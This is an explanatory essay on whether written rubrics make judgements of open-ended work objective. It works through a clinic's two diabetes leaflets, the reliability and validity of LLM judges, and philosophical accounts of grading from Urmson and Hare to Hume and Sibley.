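# Whether explicit criteria make judgements of open-ended work objective, or require trained perception

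## The question, and what "objective" can mean

Open-ended work, such as essays, legal memos and medical advice, has no answer key. Two good essays on the same topic may not share a sentence. Examiners therefore often grade such work with a rubric, a written set of criteria. A criterion is a stated feature that counts for or against a piece of work. A rubric may also include levels, weights and a rule for combining the criteria. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use rubrics to grade the text their models write, and often have another model do the grading.

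People write criteria down partly in the hope that a grade will depend on the work and not on who reads it. They disagree about how far this succeeds. One view is that explicit criteria make graded verdicts objective, where a graded verdict is an overall judgement of how good a work is, or of which of two works is better. Another is that a written criterion does little without trained perception, which is the ability to notice features that an untrained judge misses or misreads, gained through practice on examples.

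### An example

Suppose a clinic has two one-page explanations of type 2 diabetes for patients diagnosed that morning, and wants to hand out the better one. Explanation A has no factual errors, but it opens with a list of complications and uses the term HbA1c without explaining that it measures average blood sugar. Explanation B is plain and kind, but it makes one serious mistake by telling the patient to stop taking the tablets once blood sugar returns to normal. The clinic scores each page from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity and tone, giving A 5, 3 and 2, and B 3, 5 and 5.

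Those six numbers depend on the answers to three separate questions. One is which features count. The clinic chose accuracy, clarity and tone, so every judge knows what to look for, but having a list doesn't show that the clinic chose well.

Another question is whether each feature is present in the work. A doctor who has used the term HbA1c for twenty years may no longer notice that it is jargon, and a patient cannot spot a mistake about the tablets, so the two can give different scores using the same rubric. If applying criteria takes trained perception, the training matters most in judging whether a feature is present.

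The clinic must then combine the scores into one verdict. If it adds them, B wins by 13 to 10. If it counts accuracy three times, A wins by 20 to 19. A physician might reject both sums, arguing that no amount of kindness makes up for advice that could harm someone. A combination rule, which fixes how scores on several criteria become one verdict, makes the arithmetic the same for everybody, but somebody still has to choose the rule. Some philosophers go further and hold that criteria count towards a grade but never entail it.

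Criteria can help judges answer one of these questions but not another. If the rubric required the writer to explain every medical term, most judges would give the same answer about HbA1c, but they would still have to decide how much an unexplained term matters compared with a dangerous instruction.

### Kinds of rubric

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adopts a distinction from educational assessment between holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. A holistic rubric may describe what good work looks like, but the judge makes a holistic judgement, a single verdict on the whole work that isn't computed from scores on separate criteria. The clinic's rubric is analytic, meaning that the judge scores each criterion on a scale and a rule combines the scores.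 An atomic rubric breaks the criteria down into single yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the page explain every medical term it uses?"

Each step from holistic to atomic criteria leaves less for the judge to decide and makes the result depend more on whoever wrote the list. But atomic criteria can still require perception. For example, two careful readers can answer "Is the tone reassuring?" differently.

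### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to evaluate work, often the output of another model. A program sends the model a prompt containing the task, the work, the criteria and the required format of the verdict, then extracts the verdict from the model's reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the method, distinguishes grading a single answer from comparing two, and notes that either can include a reference answer where one exists.

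For grading a single answer with a rubric, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source program that sends the model a separate request for each criterion. The model replies that the answer meets the criterion, does not meet it, or gives too little to go on, and adds a sentence or two of explanation. The program then computes a weighted total:

score = (weights of the criteria met − weights of the penalties triggered) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

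The program limits results to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the clinic gives a weight of 3 to "every statement about treatment is correct", 1 to "explains every medical term" and 1 to "addresses the patient directly", with a penalty of 1 for "lists complications before treatment". Both explanations address the patient directly. Explanation A scores (3 + 1 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6, and explanation B scores (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4.

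The separate requests are meant to limit the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of a work influences the score on every criterion. Other systems show the model the whole rubric at once, which takes fewer requests.

In a comparison, the model receives the task and both answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. It need not rate how good either answer is, so the winning page may still be unfit for the clinic to hand out. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten explanations to 4,950 for a hundred, but statistical ranking models can order the explanations using only some of the pairs.

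Comparisons also introduce position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had models compare pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same result both times for 65 per cent of the pairs, and Claude-v1 for 24 per cent. This was a hard test, since people could not always tell the answers apart, and both models are long out of date. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

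Position bias varies widely among newer models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, the latest released in March 2026, and measured how far each one's rate of choosing the first position was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

### Three senses of "objective"

People who call a grade objective may mean that it is repeatable, so that the same judge would give the same work the same grade again. They may mean that it is shared, so that any competent judge would give that grade. Or they may mean that it is correct, that the work is as good as the grade implies. People often treat evidence of one as evidence of another. A program that always picks the longer of two pages is repeatable, and every copy of it makes the same choice, but the longer page isn't necessarily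 the better one to give a patient.

In practice, too, a judge's verdicts can be repeatable without being shared by other judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that LLM judges were 86 per cent consistent with themselves, but that agreement between different judges was 76 per cent. A developer who ran just one of those judges repeatedly would see the higher figure and could easily overestimate how settled the verdicts are.

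Whether a judgement is objective in the shared sense depends largely on who counts as competent. Suppose that only experienced diabetes nurses can tell that the opening of explanation A will frighten a patient, and that nearly all of them can. Scores for tone would then be objective in the shared sense, and giving them would still take trained perception. So the two views set out at the start are less opposed than they look.

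Correctness is the hardest of the three to test, because the verdict has to be checked against something outside it. The accuracy of explanation B can be checked against medical facts, and the clinic could test clarity by finding out what patients remember a week later. The only check on which page is better overall may be the considered opinion of people who know the field, and most studies rely on that. When a study reports that a judge was "accurate", it usually means that the judge agreed with human labels.

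### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of works on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that judges can agree by luck, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two judges read the same 100 answers. Each passes 80, and they give the same verdict on 80.

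| | Judge 2 passes | Judge 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge 1 fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If both judges had assigned their passes at random, they would both have passed an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both failed it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Most of the 80 per cent agreement would be expected by chance because both judges pass most answers. If each had passed only 50 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study close to that second case, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

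Kappa is misleading when one verdict dominates. If two judges each pass 95 answers out of 100 and never fail the same one, they agree on 90, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, had this problem because almost all its ratings were in one category. Safety tests, where nearly every label may be "no", have it too, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures. A reader needs both numbers and, ideally, the table they were calculated from.

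Rank correlation measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the works. The usual version is Spearman's, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of works and d is the difference between the two ranks a work receives. If two judges rank four explanations and differ only in the order of the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8.

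A judge who marks everything one level lower than a colleague has a rank correlation of 1 with that colleague and an exact agreement of zero. Rao and Callison-Burch found a smaller gap between the two measures when they compared Gemini 3 Flash with reference labels on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On the four criteria with ordered levels, rank correlations were about 0.70 to 0.79, but exact agreement was only 38 to 58 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash would therefore be of some use for sorting conversations from worse to better, but a poor choice for deciding which of them reach a pass mark.

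### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated judgements, or different judges, agree. It covers "objective" in the senses of repeatable and shared. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure, and corresponds to "objective" in the sense of correct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links each term to a kind of error. Random error scatters repeated measurements and lowers reliability. Systematic error pushes results the same way each time and lowers validity, and repeating the measurement will not reveal it.

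In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models used the same rubric to score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave identical scores for 97 per cent of the answers and the other for 92 per cent, but their rank correlations with the average score of nine human annotators were only 0.26 and 0.30. The models are old and weak, so the figures do not carry over to current judges. Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 3 8B. Of their 21 judges, it had the strongest position bias, meaning that the order of the answers swayed its verdicts, but it also had one of the highest scores for repeating its own verdicts, 0.992 out of 1.

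Agreement between different judges is better evidence than repetition by one judge, but judges can share a mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges and a classifier that returns only probabilities, on seven collections of work scored on ordered levels. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. On all seven collections, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, average kappa was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between the judges and the human labels, while human raters agreed with one another at 0.50. When the classifier was confidently wrong by the human labels, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Noise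 in the human labels, or a shared tendency to score lower than people do, could account for some of this.

Sometimes the shared mistake comes from the criterion itself. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test meant to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted. The criterion covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a colleague's error had that error counted against it. Three capable judges all reproduced the miscount under this criterion. Better judges would not have helped, because the criterion did not distinguish asserting a falsehood from reporting someone else's.

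A rubric can also leave out part of the quality it should measure. Researchers in educational measurement call this construct underrepresentation, a term associated with the psychologist Samuel Messick; the "construct" is the quality being measured. Suppose explanation A gives the date of the next blood test and a number to call, explanation B gives neither, and the clinic's rubric has no criterion for this information. The judges could agree perfectly on accuracy, clarity and tone and still recommend B, which doesn't tell the patient what to do next. Chen, Han and colleagues point to research suggesting that a list of criteria makes such omissions worse, because judges who know what to attend to may feel free to ignore everything else.

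Agreement statistics cannot detect such a gap, so validity needs a different test. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the wording, and a valid judge should keep its verdict. Others made the claim go further beyond its evidence, for instance by extending a result about one river basin to all basins, and a valid judge should change its verdict. Human annotators classified the edits. With all seven LLM judges at a comparable setting, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5 per cent of the wording edits but changed under only 31.9 per cent of the edits that increased overclaiming. The study covers only overclaiming, and judges may do better on other qualities.

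Scores can also be checked against a later outcome. One study that Chen, Han and colleagues describe compared rubric scores with business conversion rates, the share of contacts that ended in a sale or similar result. Some criteria predicted the outcome well and others hardly at all, and adding them all together gave a weaker prediction than the useful criteria alone. The clinic could run a similar check by giving each page to a group of patients and asking them a week later when they should take their tablets.

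## Philosophical analysis: do the criteria for a grade settle the grade?

Suppose everyone at the clinic agrees about what is on the two pages, including the list of complications that opens explanation A and the mistake about the tablets in explanation B. Does a verdict on either page follow from those facts, or must somebody add something to reach one? British philosophers argued about this in the 1950s. Most cared about moral verdicts, such as "Jones is a good man", but an early and much-discussed contribution was about grading fruit.

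### Urmson's apples

In "On Grading" (1950), J. O. Urmson argued that to call something good or bad is to grade it, so philosophers should look at how people grade things for a living. One of his examples was "Super", a real label for apples. It was the top grade under Britain's pre-war National Mark scheme, above Extra Fancy, Fancy and Domestic, according to a ministerial answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1959).

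Urmson thought that "good" means the same whether people apply it to apples, guns or cricketers, and that only the criteria change. For apples, the criteria are size, ripeness and colour. On this view, most disagreements are easy to resolve, because both sides share the criteria and differ only about the facts. Brand Blanshard, a critic of the view, illustrates it in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* with two people who disagree about whether Jones is a good man until one of them learns that Jones does pay his debts. Similarly, a nurse who thinks explanation B is good will probably change her mind when a colleague points to the sentence about the tablets.

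The harder problem is how the features relate to the label. Urmson considered three existing answers:

- Naturalism holds that the features are what the label means, or that the label follows from them by definition. "This page is good" would be shorthand for "this page is accurate, clear and kind".
- Intuitionism holds that goodness is a further property. The features guarantee it, but no definition makes this so, and a person has to see that it is so.
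- Emotivism holds that the features cause a favourable feeling, which the word "good" expresses.

He rejected all three. On his own account, applying a label is an act in which the grader makes a choice and commits himself to choosing the same way in similar cases. This explains, better than the other accounts do, how someone can measure an apple's size and colour without grading it, and how a grader who dislikes apples can still label one Super. The commitment also puts some constraint on later grades. If the clinic rejects explanation B because of the tablets, it has to reject the next page with the same mistake.

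Urmson saw that when people disagree about the criteria themselves, they cannot settle the dispute by applying those criteria. Asking which of two moral codes is more "enlightened" does not help either, because "enlightened" is another grading word and nobody has the authority to decide the matter. He found some hope in people's broad agreement about what makes a code enlightened. Few would deny that better health, wealth and happiness among the people who live under a code count in its favour.

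Apple grading has an authority that can settle disputes over the criteria. When a growers' association in Kent wanted different grades, the minister offered to put the proposal to a committee of growers, wholesalers and retailers (Hansard, 1955). Teachers often have no such authority. Cahn (2025), in *A Question about Grading*, maintains that a grade should represent an expert's judgement of the quality of a student's work in a course. His reviewer Michael Goldman suggests that intellectual progress might count too, and describes a native French speaker who gets perfect marks in introductory French and learns nothing. Cahn and Goldman can agree on every fact about that student and still give different grades.

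Blanshard thought Urmson's position was unstable. An act is neither true nor false, so he couldn't see how evidence could support one. This part of the objection is weak, because people choose routes and treatments for good or bad reasons even though a choice isn't true or false. His stronger point is that Urmson allowed that people can be right or wrong about which criteria to use, and so needed to explain why the judgement "this page is good" can't be right or wrong in the same way.

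### Hare on describing and commending

Urmson's article drew a response in the journal *Mind*, Karl Britton's *Mr. Urmson on Grading* (1951). A year later, in *The Language of Morals*, R. M. Hare made the distinction between the meaning of "good" and the criteria for it part of a full theory. Hare held that "good" has two kinds of meaning. Its evaluative meaning, to commend, is the same for fire extinguishers and sonatas. Its descriptive meaning is the information it gives about a thing's features, which varies with the thing and with the speaker's standards. A nurse who knows what a colleague looks for can infer, when that colleague calls a page good, that it probably contains no jargon.

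Hare argued that no list of features entails the evaluation, meaning that someone can accept the list and deny the evaluation without contradiction. His reasoning was roughly that to commend something is to guide choices, so a commendation works rather like an instruction. No instruction follows from facts alone. The statement "this page is accurate, clear and kind" entails nothing about which page to hand out unless someone adds a premise such as "hand out pages that are accurate, clear and kind". That premise is itself a standard, which the clinic has to adopt.

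He also argued against defining "good" by a list of features, because people use the word to commend things. If "good explanation" meant "accurate, clear and kind explanation", nobody could use "good" to commend a page for being accurate, clear and kind. They could say only that it had those features.

In the usual illustration, two people agree about every quality of a wine but disagree about whether it is good. *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* (2005), a post on a philosophy blog, uses this example and then objects that Hare's kind of view confuses evaluating with being moved to act. An examiner can evaluate an essay against criteria without wanting anything from it. Blanshard adds that people judge the past, which no instruction can change. A historian can call a leaflet from 1925 bad even though no patient will read it again. Hare answered that censure is meant to guide similar choices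 in the future, but this seems strained in the historian's case.

Even if Hare is right about the logic, the missing premise rarely causes trouble in practice. Suppose a doctor asks why accuracy about the tablets matters so much, and is told that patients who stop taking them may become seriously ill. The doctor could then ask why that matters, and Hare thought a complete answer would describe a whole way of life, which a person must in the end decide whether to adopt. Two people who work in a clinic will almost never have to go that far, because they already share the premise that patients should not come to harm. Hare's argument shows that the facts alone don't entail the verdict, but the facts and widely shared standards together can still leave very little room for disagreement.

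### Geach and Foot

Peter Geach thought Hare and his colleagues had misread the grammar of "good". In *Good and Evil* (1956), he compares "red car" with "good car". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyesight sees that it is a car, together they know it is a red car. They couldn't pool information this way to learn that it is a good car, because there is no such thing as being just good. Geach calls adjectives like "good" attributive. "Big" is another, since a big flea is not a big animal.

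This gave Geach a reply to an argument for Hare's view. The argument is that the features that make a knife good differ from those that make a stomach good, so all that the uses of "good" share is commendation. Geach compares the word to "the square of". You square 3 by multiplying it by 3, and 5 by multiplying it by 5, so no single multiplier works for every number. But "the square of" isn't ambiguous, and each number has a fixed square. In the same way, he argues, the kind of thing fixes what makes a good one, whatever people's tastes. To call a man a good burglar is to describe him, and few people who say it are commending him.

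The account works well for the patient explanation. Geach says that someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't really know what the word means, and so can't know what a good one is. Anyone who understands the purpose of a page for newly diagnosed patients can see that the mistake about the tablets counts against it. A reader who prefers B because it is charming has overlooked that purpose. Turp says explicitly in *Goodness* that a judge must grasp what kind of thing something is before evaluating it as a good example of that kind. He finds the clearest cases among artefacts, and a leaflet is an artefact.

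But some kinds of thing supply clearer standards than others. Geach admits that "good man" is much harder than "good knife", and says that "event" is too empty a word to supply any standard. An essay falls in between. Some examiners set essays to find out what students know and others to see whether they can think, and each purpose supports different criteria. W. B. Gallie (1955), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that concepts such as art and democracy have no single correct general use, because different groups use them for different ends. If "good essay" is like that, examiners can disagree about the criteria without any of them misunderstanding the phrase. Even a clear purpose may not determine how much weight each criterion should get. The clinic can tell from the page's purpose that fright and jargon both count against A, but not which is worse.

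In *Moral Arguments*, Philippa Foot (1958) attacks the idea that people can choose for themselves what counts as a reason, using the word "rude" as her example. Calling behaviour rude condemns it, so the word has the evaluative force that Hare described. It also applies only to behaviour that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Suppose a man accepts that some behaviour does this but denies that it is rude. Foot asks what he would call rude. If he replies "walking slowly up to a front door", he has stopped using the concept of rudeness, rather than formed an unusual opinion about it. Foot concludes that in this case a factual premise entails an evaluation.

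The man can avoid the conclusion only by refusing to discuss rudeness at all. A defender of Hare can say that this is enough, since it shows that the facts settle the judgement only for people who have accepted the practice. One can also doubt that Foot's premise is purely factual. People sometimes take offence where there was no real disrespect, and deciding when this has happened depends on a view of what respect requires.

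Foot's more cautious claim is more useful for grading. She distinguishes facts that entail an evaluation from facts that count as evidence for it, and says that the second relation is her main concern. She argues that people can't decide for themselves what is evidence of moral wrongness, any more than they can decide what is evidence of a brain tumour. Similarly, a grader who agrees that explanation B will lead patients to stop their treatment, but says that this is no mark against it, is no longer grading patient explanations, even leniently. But knowing that a feature must count isn't enough to determine the grade.

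Foot also grants that arguments break down, often because one person can't see what the other is getting at. She writes that much depends on "experience and imagination" in such discussions, as in literary criticism. A year later, Frank Sibley made a similar point central to his account of aesthetic terms.

### Criteria that can be defeated

Foot's second relation resembles one that many philosophers have found in Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933–34, Wittgenstein distinguished criteria from symptoms. Suppose doctors define angina, in the old sense of a throat infection, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus is then a criterion of angina, because the bacillus is part of the definition. An inflamed throat is a symptom, which experience has shown to go with the disease. Doctors could discover that a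 symptom is less reliable than they thought, but they couldn't discover this about the defining criterion without changing what they mean by "angina".

Rubrics often mix symptoms with criteria. Short sentences are a symptom of clarity, because tests with readers have shown that they usually help. A criterion of clarity is that the intended readers can understand the page, which we know without testing anyone. The difference matters when writers know the rubric, because they can chop a confusing paragraph into short sentences without making it clearer, and a judge who looks only at sentence length will give it a better mark.

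In the angina example, the criterion settles whether someone has angina. Later readers of Wittgenstein, among them Gordon Baker in "Criteria: A New Foundation for Semantics" (1974), found a looser relation between criterion and verdict in his remarks on pain. A man's groaning and clutching his leg is a reason to say he is in pain, and anyone who doesn't see this doesn't understand the word "pain". But if he turns out to be an actor on a stage, the reason no longer holds. On this reading, a criterion supports a verdict because of what the words mean, but further facts can defeat that support.

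If a set of facts F entails a verdict V, then F together with any further fact D still entails V. But if F only supports V defeasibly, F and D together may not support V, or may even support the opposite verdict. Geach makes the related point that people who want a knife will normally choose one they think good, where "normally" is neither a definition nor a rough statistical finding. Most chess moves are legal in the same sense, because a game in which most moves were illegal wouldn't be chess.

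Explanation B uses plain words, which is a reason to call a patient explanation good. The instruction about the tablets defeats that reason. A points system would also not capture the fact that the plain wording makes the page more dangerous, because patients who might have skipped a muddled instruction will understand this one and follow it.

In "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge" (1982), John McDowell objects that if a criterion can be satisfied when the verdict is false, then a person who knows only that it is satisfied doesn't know that the verdict is true. In grading, telling the judge to look for defeaters as well doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can list them all in advance. The clinic can add "contains no dangerous instruction" to its rubric, but a page that meets this criterion may still give the phone number of a ward that closed last year.

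*On the Fruitful Fusion of Williamson’s, Sorensen’s and Fine’s Theories Of Vagueness*, an essay on the website 3:16 AM, applies the idea to school examinations. It proposes that examiners treat separate criteria as "defeasible evidence for the whole". Its example is a student's answer on *Macbeth* that ignores the historical context the mark scheme expects but gives an original and closely argued reading of the play's dramatic structure. Examiners would normally require context as evidence of understanding, but could accept other evidence in exceptional scripts. A specialist panel would mark those scripts twice and write down its reasons. The essay also describes the opposite failure, in which an additive rubric gives a high mark to an answer whose context, quotations and alternative readings get in each other's way.

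This middle position fits judgements of a page's quality better than the alternatives do. It explains why a grader can't ignore the tablets, which on Hare's theory is a matter of decision. It also explains why a page can satisfy a sensible list of criteria and still be bad, which is possible under naturalism only if the list is incomplete. Its weakness is that it gives no method for deciding when a criterion has been defeated.

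### Borderline cases

People can agree on the criteria, and agree that no defeater is present, and still not know which grade to give. The 3:16 AM essay separates three reasons for this. The first is ambiguity, where markers read an instruction differently. For example, "critical evaluation" might mean giving counterarguments or assessing the evidence. The second is noise, which comes from tired markers and other accidents of the procedure. The third is vagueness in the concepts themselves, since words such as "coherent" and "insightful" have no sharp boundary even for people who use them well. Clearer wording can remove ambiguity, and better procedures can reduce noise, but neither removes vagueness.

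If a writer adds twenty unexplained medical terms to a perfectly clear page, one at a time, the page ends up unclear, but no single term seems to make the difference.

The philosophers Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen hold that there is a sharp boundary and that nobody can know where it is. Williamson's reason is that knowledge requires a margin for error. A judge can know that a page with four terms is clear only if a page with five would also be clear, since otherwise the judge would be right only by luck. If judges could know of every clear page that it is clear, they could know this of the page with no terms, so the page with one term would be clear too. Repeating this step twenty times gives the false result that the last page is clear. There must therefore be some clear pages that nobody can know are clear.

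Kit Fine holds that vagueness belongs to the whole series of pages. In his view, it makes no sense to deny that a particular page is either clear or not clear, but we can coherently deny that every page in the series is either definitely clear or definitely not clear.

On either view, more detailed descriptions of each grade will not get rid of borderline cases. When competent judges disagree over such a case, Williamson and Sorensen hold that one judge is wrong and nobody can find out which, while Fine holds that there may be no right answer to find. Only evidence from examiners could show how much of their disagreement in practice comes from vagueness and how much from ambiguity and noise.

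One practical response is to give borderline cases their own grade. In *A Triage Theory of Grading*, Rapaport (2011) recommends only three grades: full credit for an answer that is clearly or substantially correct, minimal credit for one that is clearly or substantially incorrect, and partial credit for everything else. Examiners then have fewer boundaries to argue about. But "clearly correct" and "clearly incorrect" are also vague, so the middle grade has borderline cases at both ends.

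### When a grade is stipulated

An institution can also fix a grade by definition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States Standards for Grades of Apples* (2002), an apple that meets every requirement for "U.S. Extra Fancy" has that grade. The clinic could likewise rule that "pass" means that all five boxes on a form are ticked, which would make naturalism true of the word "pass".

Passing under a stipulated rule differs in kind from being judged good. If the rule says that a page passes when all five boxes are ticked, someone who sees five ticks and asks whether the page passed hasn't understood the rule. It is still sensible to ask whether a page that passed is any good. No further fact about the page can defeat the stipulated pass, but a dangerous sentence can defeat the reasons for calling the page good.

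Even with this rule, somebody has to decide whether to tick each box, which can be as hard as grading the whole. USDA's *Apple Grades & Standards* requires an Extra Fancy apple to be "fairly well formed" and "mature but not overripe", and both phrases are vague. The University of Arizona's *Standards for Grading Philosophy Papers* lists criteria for a B, one of which is that the paper considers significant objections and replies to them. A marker could treat these criteria as boxes to tick, but would still have to judge which objections are significant. The same document explains to students why competent work without significant errors doesn't earn an A.

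Somebody must also choose the boxes. If none of the five boxes covers medication, explanation B may pass. The clinic can't deny that B passed, but it can change the form, and its reason will be that B is a bad page. So the clinic still relies on the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace. Staff and patients are also likely to take "pass" as a recommendation, however the form defines it.

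## Philosophical analysis: does it take training to see that a criterion is met?

Anyone filling in the clinic's form has to decide whether a particular page falls under a general rule. Immanuel Kant gave a reason for thinking that no further rule can replace this decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, he defined judgement in the *Critique of Pure Reason* as the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule. Suppose the clinic's rule is that a page must explain every medical term. A nurse who isn't sure whether "positive" is a medical term in "your test was positive" could ask for a second rule for which words count. She would then have to decide whether "positive" falls under the second rule, and if every such decision needed another rule, she would never finish. At some point she has to recognise that a case fits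 a rule without consulting another one. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but can't learn from instructions.

The regress shows that the chain of rules must end somewhere, but not that the last step is difficult. If the clinic defines a medical term as any word missing from a list of 3,000 common words, the last step is looking up a word, which a child can do. A machine that sorts apples by size needs no judgement, because the small ones fall through a hole. But the clinic's definition misses some words that can confuse patients. "Positive" is a common word, and a patient may still think that a positive result is good news. Kant's argument leaves open whether the clinic can replace the criteria it cares about with ones that anybody can apply, and how much it would lose by doing so.

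### Hume's wine tasters

Some people may perceive more in a work than others do. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how anyone could prove this. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

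Hume calls this ability delicacy of taste. People have it if their senses miss nothing and can pick out every ingredient in a mixture. He adds that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but they would have found it harder to convince the bystanders.

The key proves that there was leather and iron in the cask, but not that the wine was good or that a trace of leather makes wine worse. Each man also missed what the other tasted, so they would have disagreed on the criterion "tastes of leather", although both had noticed something real that the company had missed. When expert judges disagree about a criterion, they may be guessing, or each may be noticing a different part of what is there.

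An essay contains nothing like the key in Hume's wine barrel, which proved the tasters right. Hume relies instead on general principles drawn from works that have pleased people in many countries and ages. To convince a bad critic, you show him a principle, illustrate it with examples whose effect he feels, and then show that the same quality is present in the work that didn't affect him. The clinic could try this on a doctor who doesn't find the opening of explanation A frightening. A leaflet that opened with a photograph of an amputated foot would probably frighten him, and the clinic could tell him that a list of complications is frightening in the same way, though less so. He might deny that, however, and the principle can't settle the disagreement. Asking newly diagnosed patients how they felt after the first paragraph would be a better check.

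Hume thought that practice improves delicacy of taste. On his account, beginners have a confused response to a work and can say at most that the whole is good or bad. With experience they come to see the merits and faults of each part. If he is right, novices find it harder to score separate criteria than to give an overall verdict, so an analytic rubric may not make the job easier for them.

Hume then described the "true judges", critics who have delicacy and practice, compare many works, reason well and are free of prejudice. Their joint verdict, he held, is the standard of taste. This risks being circular, since we might pick out the good critics by whether they like good works. Tests like the key reduce that risk. For example, the clinic could plant small faults in some pages and choose as judges the people who find them. That would identify people who notice a lot, but it wouldn't show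 that they weigh what they notice sensibly.

### Sibley on terms that need taste

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel has many characters, but it takes taste to tell that the painting is serene or that an episode in the novel strikes a false note. By "taste" he means an ability to notice things, not personal liking. He calls words such as "serene" aesthetic terms and points out that people also apply them to faces, furniture and much else. A criterion such as "has a reassuring tone" seems to contain an aesthetic term.

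Aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase is delicate because of its pale colour and its curve, and if someone calls it delicate it is fair to ask what makes it so. But Sibley argues that no list of ordinary features is ever enough to guarantee that the vase is delicate. He compares "delicate" with three other kinds of concept:

- Four equal sides and four right angles make any figure a square.
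- "Intelligent" has an open-ended list of relevant features, such as mastering facts and solving chess problems. No single feature is necessary, but each counts only in favour, and a person who has enough of them is undeniably intelligent.
- A valid contract, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a defeasible concept, needs an offer, an acceptance and nothing such as fraud to defeat them.

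Someone can hear a full description of a vase, be assured that nothing unusual has been left out, and still reasonably wonder whether it is delicate.

One reason is that closely related qualities share the same ordinary features. Pale colours and slim, gently curving lines are typical of delicate things, but also of insipid ones. Another is that the same feature can have opposite effects in different works. Regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous. Short sentences, frequent use of "you" and a promise that treatment works might make the clinic's page reassuring or patronising.

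However, ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic term. A painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. A page that consists only of a list of complications can't be reassuring, and the clinic could safely write that into a rubric. Sibley also allows a few exceptions where ordinary features show that a term does apply. With glassware, thinner often does mean more delicate, and some descriptions of a face may leave no doubt that it is ugly.

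Sibley imagines a man without taste who hides the fact by working out rules from observation. The man is often right, but Sibley insists that he has guessed that the object is delicate rather than seen that it is. A slight change in the object could ruin his calculations without his noticing, and other people could easily deceive him with a false explanation. This is persuasive about what the man understands, but less so about how often he would be wrong, which depends on how good his rules are.

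The argument probably covers less than half of the clinic's rubric. Accuracy about the tablets, for example, isn't a matter of taste. "Considers significant objections", from the philosophy rubric in the previous section, looks more like "intelligent" than like "delicate". But Sibley says that even "intelligent" can't be applied mechanically, because every clever student is clever in a different way, and judges have to learn from examples and precedents. A criterion may therefore require training on examples without requiring taste.

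Sibley's *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (2001), first published in 1965, separates aesthetic judgements from verdicts, which are purely evaluative. "The opening is frightening" is an aesthetic judgement or something close to one, and "this is a bad page" is a verdict. The previous section covered the step from criteria to verdict. Sibley's 1959 argument concerns an earlier step, judging from the words on the page whether a criterion is met.

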